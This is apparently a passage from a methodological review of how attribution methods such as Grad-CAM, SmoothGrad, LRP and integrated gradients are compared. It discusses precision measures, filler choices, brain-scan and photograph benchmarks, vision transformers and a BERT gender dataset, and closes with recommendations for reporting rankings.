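Fresz and colleagues also checked whether the ranking of methods was consistent across images. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on every image and about 0 if the orders are random. For precision on ResNet50, alpha was 0.88 when the mosaics showed only cats and sports cars, and 0.71 for the full range of classes. For VGG11 it stayed below 0.6. Even a clear average ranking may therefore not show which method is best for a particular image. Consistency doesn't make a measure valid either, because a map that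 marks only one pixel in the right photograph would have perfect precision.

Cedro and Chlebus propose dual-polarity precision, which averages the share of positive attribution inside the marked region and the share of negative attribution outside it. A method with no negative scores can reach at most 0.5. The table compares this measure with rank accuracy, the share of the highest-scoring pixels that fall inside the region, for a ResNet-50 that distinguishes cats from dogs. The network was pretrained to classify ordinary photographs.

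| Method | Rank accuracy | Dual-polarity precision |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.458 | 0.225 |
| Feature permutation | 0.372 | 0.508 |
| Gradient | 0.367 | 0.500 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.358 | 0.500 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.356 | 0.500 |

Grad-CAM ranks first on one measure and last on the other. Its score of 0.225 means that 45% of its positive attribution fell on the animal, which covers about 30% of the average picture. The three methods below feature permutation score 0.500, which is what a method would get by assigning positive and negative scores at random. Comparing the numbers in the last column directly would therefore rank random scores above Grad-CAM.

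Changing the cut-off can also reverse a ranking, according to *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025), which compares methods on medical images. Gradient-based methods did better with low cut-offs, while LIME's results hardly depended on the cut-off. The paper proposes measuring the overlap between the map and the known region at every cut-off and reporting the area under the resulting curve.

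### The reference input

A deletion test favours integrated gradients if the researcher uses the same values for the filler and the baseline. In a linear model, replacing feature $i$ with the value $b_i$ lowers the output by

$$w_i\,(x_i - b_i),$$

which is exactly the score that integrated gradients gives with a baseline of $b_i$.

Suppose a linear model has weights 1 and 2, and the features are 5 and 2. With zero as the filler, removing each feature separately lowers the output by 5 and 4, so a good ranking puts the first feature on top. If the filler is instead each feature's average, say 4 and 0, the output falls by 1 and 4, so the second feature should come first, even though the model and input are the same.

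Picard and colleagues, who found that deletion rankings change with the filler, also tested insertion with 11 fillers and 14,000 explanations. The insertion rankings were much more stable, but this may be because the test favors whichever method soonest makes the image resemble the training images. An insertion test starts with an image made entirely of filler, and 80% of the score came from images very unlike the training images, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from fairly normal images.

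A good filler should remove information without making the image strange. None of the existing fillers Picard and colleagues tested did both, and the network confidently recognised a class in most images made of filler alone. They propose generating a filler for each network by searching for an image that produces no activity in the network's second-to-last layer. This improved the trade-off, but it makes networks harder to compare because each is tested with a different filler.

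### Enough trained networks

Testing more images can't make up for testing too few networks. Suppose a method's average score varies between training runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{net}}$, and its scores within a run vary between images with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{img}}$. With $M$ networks and $N$ different images for each, the standard error of the overall average is

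$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{net}}^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{img}}^2}{MN}}.$$

Cedro and Chlebus trained each model three times and used 200 images per run. If $\sigma_{\text{net}}$ were 0.05 and $\sigma_{\text{img}}$ were 0.3, that design would have a standard error of 0.031. Using 2,000 images per run would only reduce it to 0.029. Spreading the original 600 images over 30 networks would reduce it to 0.015, but training 30 networks takes far more compute. The averages in their study varied little between runs, but checking this requires training more than one network.

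Running every method on the same networks and images also makes the ranking fairer. If one network raises every method's score, the increase cancels out when the researcher compares the methods.

### Brain scans with a known source

A fair ranking may still apply only to the kind of data that produced it. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) first trained networks to estimate age from brain scans and compared explanations for 142 people with multiple sclerosis with those for similar people without it. The methods disagreed in a way that matters to doctors. LRP, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation indicated that the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, contributed more to the patients' age estimates, while SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT and gradient times input indicated that the area around the ventricles contributed less.

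The benchmark for finding out which methods to trust uses about 45,000 scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. It leaves the scans unaltered and changes what the network has to predict. Obvious targets such as the volume of the hippocampus would be unsuitable because they are related to head size, age and the size of other brain structures. A network could estimate hippocampal volume from the ventricles, and a map that highlighted the ventricles would then be correct.

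Siegel and colleagues therefore removed the part of each measurement that other regions could predict. They took up to 444 measurements of other structures and summarised them as principal components, $c_1, c_2, \dots$, which capture the main ways in which brains differ overall. They then used linear regression to predict the target measurement $y$ from these components and kept the remainder:

$$\tilde y = y - \beta_0 - \sum_k \beta_k c_k.$$

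They did this for ten measurements of volume, thickness, surface area or brightness. They chose the number of components by eye, using maps of where the corrected value still correlated with the scan.

As a check, they blanked out the target region and trained new networks on the altered scans. With the whole brain visible, networks explained between 27% and 88% of the variation in the corrected values. Without the target region, the networks explained at most 4% for nine of the ten measurements. For the tenth, the brain stem, they still explained 31%, probably because its outline remained visible in the surrounding tissue.

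This check has a gap, which the researchers discuss in their supplement. The corrected value is a measurement minus an estimate based on the rest of the brain, so a network may need the rest of the brain to calculate it. Those other regions act as suppressor variables, which are useless without the target region. Blanking out the target would therefore make predictions fail even if the network relied heavily on the other regions. In the main text, the researchers count any attribution outside the target as a mistake, which is right by the data standard but not necessarily by the model standard.

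### How they counted hits and false positives

For each scan, Siegel and colleagues ranked about 100 brain regions by the 99th percentile of the scores inside them. A method got a hit if the target was among the top three. To count false positives, they widened the target region by 2 cm to form a mask $M$. A scan counted as a false positive if any score outside the mask exceeded the 99th percentile of the scores inside it:

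$$\max_{i \notin M} e_i \;>\; Q_{0.99}\big(\{e_j : j \in M\}\big).$$

The wide margin keeps methods from being penalized for highlighting the target's surroundings. Descriptions of the blanking check differ on whether it removed a margin of 2 cm or 2 mm, but either would support this rule, because the scan beyond 2 cm carried almost no information about the target by itself.

A single bright point outside the mask is enough to fail, and missing the target makes failure more likely because it lowers the threshold. The failure rate therefore combines false alarms with misses. Random numbers would fail almost every time, since about 1% of the many points outside the mask would exceed the threshold, so a rate near 1 is no better than chance.

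The table gives the results for eight of the measurements. The LRP column shows the range across four versions of the method.

| Target | False positives: LRP | False positives: SmoothGrad | Hits: Grad-CAM | Hits: SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 0.11–0.45 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Putamen, brightness | 0.26–0.48 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Caudate, volume | 0.29–0.59 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
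| Hippocampus, volume | 0.41–0.72 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.86–0.99 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 0.63–0.86 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 0.23–0.35 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.08–0.22 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.99 |

SmoothGrad found the target almost every time and rarely highlighted anything far from it. Suppressors are unlikely to explain LRP's false positives completely, because SmoothGrad's gradients should also respond to any suppressors the network uses. But the researchers kept only the top 1% of scores in each map, which could have removed many suppressors that SmoothGrad gave small scores.

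Grad-CAM's results varied widely from target to target. Using a finer map from an earlier layer raised its hit rate for the hippocampus from 0.06 to 0.65, but lowered it for the caudate from 0.84 to 0.08. Without ground truth, a user would have no way to choose the right layer for each target.

Harder tasks gave similar results. In one, the researchers invented two diseases, each defined by a high value for one corrected measurement and a low value for another, and a correct map had to highlight both measured regions. The networks were 83% and 80% accurate, but answering "healthy" every time would have been about 75% accurate, so the networks had learned the rules only partly. In another task, networks estimated the volume of small lesions in the brain's white matter and explained 93% of its variation. SmoothGrad located the lesions best, and it also did well when the researchers repeated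 the main tests with a different network design, DenseNet-121.

### The opposite ranking on photographs

Siegel and colleagues then ran the same methods on 7,769 ImageNet photographs, using the outline of the main object as the correct answer. LRP and Grad-CAM, which had done badly on brain scans, put a large share of their attribution on the object. SmoothGrad did comparatively poorly. The researchers conclude that LRP and Grad-CAM suit photographs, which tend to contain distinct objects with sharp edges, and that scans lack these features.

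The reversal is also consistent with Grad-CAM's good results in BAM, where its coarse maps may have suited the large pasted objects. But size can't be the whole explanation, because finer maps didn't consistently help on scans. Siegel and colleagues suggest that the last layer represents whole objects, while a brain measurement may depend on simple differences in brightness that earlier layers detect.

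They suspect that LRP did poorly because of the particular rules it used for dividing up the score, which researchers had tuned to give clear outlines in photographs. Gradient times input, which is equivalent to LRP with its simplest rule, did well on scans. A ranking that lists "LRP" as one method can therefore hide the choice of rule, which may matter more than the choice of method.

The two halves of the comparison differ in more than the type of image, however:

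| Step | Brain scans | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Region checked by blanking it out | Outline of the object, unchecked |
| Signs | Absolute values | Positive scores only |
| Scores kept | Top 1% | Top 5% |
| Blurring | Slight | None mentioned |
| Network's task | Mostly estimating a number | Naming a class |

Blurring could be important, since it helped noisy gradient maps in Rao and colleagues' experiments. SmoothGrad may have benefited from it on scans without the same help on photographs. The object's outline is also doubtful as ground truth, because a network can recognise a boat partly from the water. Siegel and colleagues report that changing the cut-off made little difference to the rankings, but they don't test the other steps separately. The failures on scans are convincing by themselves, but it is less certain how much of the reversal comes from the images and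 how much from the processing.

### Other network designs

Rankings can also change between networks tested on the same images. On the pet photographs, Cedro and Chlebus found that Grad-CAM had the highest rank accuracy of the five methods on all nine convolutional networks and the lowest on both vision transformers. On the transformers, the differences between methods were small and no method scored far above the 0.30 expected from a random ranking, so there is stronger evidence that Grad-CAM lost its advantage than that it became the worst method.

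*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) also found that rankings from convolutional networks don't carry over to vision transformers. However, it recommends Grad-CAM as a default for transformers because it takes little compute and is generally reliable. The exception is transformers with linear attention, a faster approximation of the usual attention calculation, where Grad-CAM's maps scattered across the background. This verdict is more favourable than Cedro and Chlebus's, perhaps because of the particular transformers tested. Cedro and Chlebus used only the original design and had to decide which of its layers to use in place of a convolutional one.

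Another proposal is to measure how much a network's results depend on the method. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) asks benchmarks to calculate, for each model $M$,

$$\sigma^2_{\text{method}}(M) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{a \in \mathcal A}\big(S_{M,a} - \bar S_M\big)^2,$$

where $S_{M,a}$ is the stability of the model's explanations under method $a$, $\mathcal A$ is the set of methods, and $\bar S_M$ is the average over them. A large value is a useful warning that a claim about the model depends on the choice of method. The paper also wants benchmarks to penalise models with large values, which is harder to justify. If four methods score 0.8 and a faulty fifth method scores 0.2, the variance is 0.058. Without the fifth method it would be zero, though the model would be the same.

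### Retraining different parts of a language model

Wilming, Dox and colleagues (2026) show in *GECOBench* that results for text can depend on which parts of a model the researcher trains. They took 1,610 sentences from plot summaries of novels on Wikipedia and wrote a male, a female and a non-binary version of each. In one dataset they changed every gendered word, so "She touches the heart of her Aunt" became "He touches the heart of his Uncle". In the other they changed only words that refer to the subject, so "Aunt" stayed the same. The model has to identify the version, and the changed words are the correct explanation.

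They started with BERT, which had already been trained on a large body of text, and trained different parts of it on this task. The embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent words before the model combines them. The last row shows a small model trained only on these sentences. Accuracies are averages over five training runs.

| Parts trained on the task | Accuracy, all gendered words (%) | Accuracy, subject only (%) |
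|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | 56.6 |
| Classifier | 98.7 | 90.2 |
| Classifier and new embeddings | 99.8 | 96.6 |
| Classifier and existing embeddings | 99.8 | 97.4 |
| Classifier, existing embeddings and attention | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| Small model from scratch | 99.5 | 85.1 |

In the dataset with all gendered words changed, attribution methods put more of their scores on the right words when the researchers trained the embeddings but not the attention layers than when they trained both, although accuracy was practically the same. More retraining therefore doesn't always improve explanations. The ranking also differed between models, with integrated gradients doing best overall on the BERT models and gradient times input doing best on the small model.

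Wilming and colleagues attribute the lower scores partly to gender stereotypes that BERT had learned earlier. This is plausible, but if BERT uses a stereotyped word, a map that highlights it is correct by the model standard. They apply the data standard, under which none of the methods did as well as a baseline that measures how strongly each word is associated with the label, without using the model. In the subject-only dataset, most methods put less than a quarter of their attribution on the changed words. The model may have a good reason to use other words here, since it must determine which pronoun refers to the subject.

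The small model's accuracy on that dataset also had a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points across the five runs. A researcher who trained it only once could have been explaining a model that had hardly learned the task.

### From easy tests to hard ones

Yang and Kim present BAM as an inexpensive check to run before studies with people. Ruling methods out this way assumes that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. By the same reasoning, methods that did poorly on Pando's small models would probably do poorly on harder tests too.

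SmoothGrad is a counterexample if photographs are an easier test than brain scans. It did worse than the plain gradient on BAM's IDR and IIR and comparatively poorly on ImageNet, but it was the most reliable method on brain scans. Scans may be harder for people to read, and perhaps for networks to learn from, but no harder for SmoothGrad to explain.

An attribution method can also appear to fail because the network finds the images hard to classify. Fresz and colleagues made mosaics of two similar breeds, the Bernese mountain dog and the Greater Swiss mountain dog, and the attribution methods did much worse on these than on cats and cars. But a network that can't tell the breeds apart probably responds to both, so a correct map would highlight both.

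The argument is stronger when researchers know why a method failed and can expect the cause to persist. For example, multiplying by the pixel's value gives black pixels no credit in any image that stores black as zero, however difficult the task. But the plain gradient failed on one version of WOMBAT's networks because their last step was flat. Someone who had seen only that version might have rejected the gradient for networks on which it works well.

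Passing an easy test is no guarantee either, since Grad-CAM did well in BAM and badly on scans.

### Reporting a comparison

A researcher who wants others to be able to rely on a ranking could follow these steps:

1. Say whether the correct answer describes the data or the model, and how you checked it.
2. List the layer, map size, reference input, blurring, cut-off and treatment of signs for each method, along with the exact version of the method. Give results at the usual settings and at a common layer and resolution.
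3. Tune every method with the same effort, on images you don't use in the final test.
4. Train several networks, run all the methods on each, and report the variation between networks separately from the variation between images.
5. Report false positives and misses separately, next to the scores of random, uniform and edge-filter maps.
6. Repeat the comparison with other reasonable settings. If two methods change places, report them as tied.
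7. Test the ranking on another network design and on data like those the method will have to explain. If those data have no known answers, plant one or change the prediction target, as Siegel and colleagues did.
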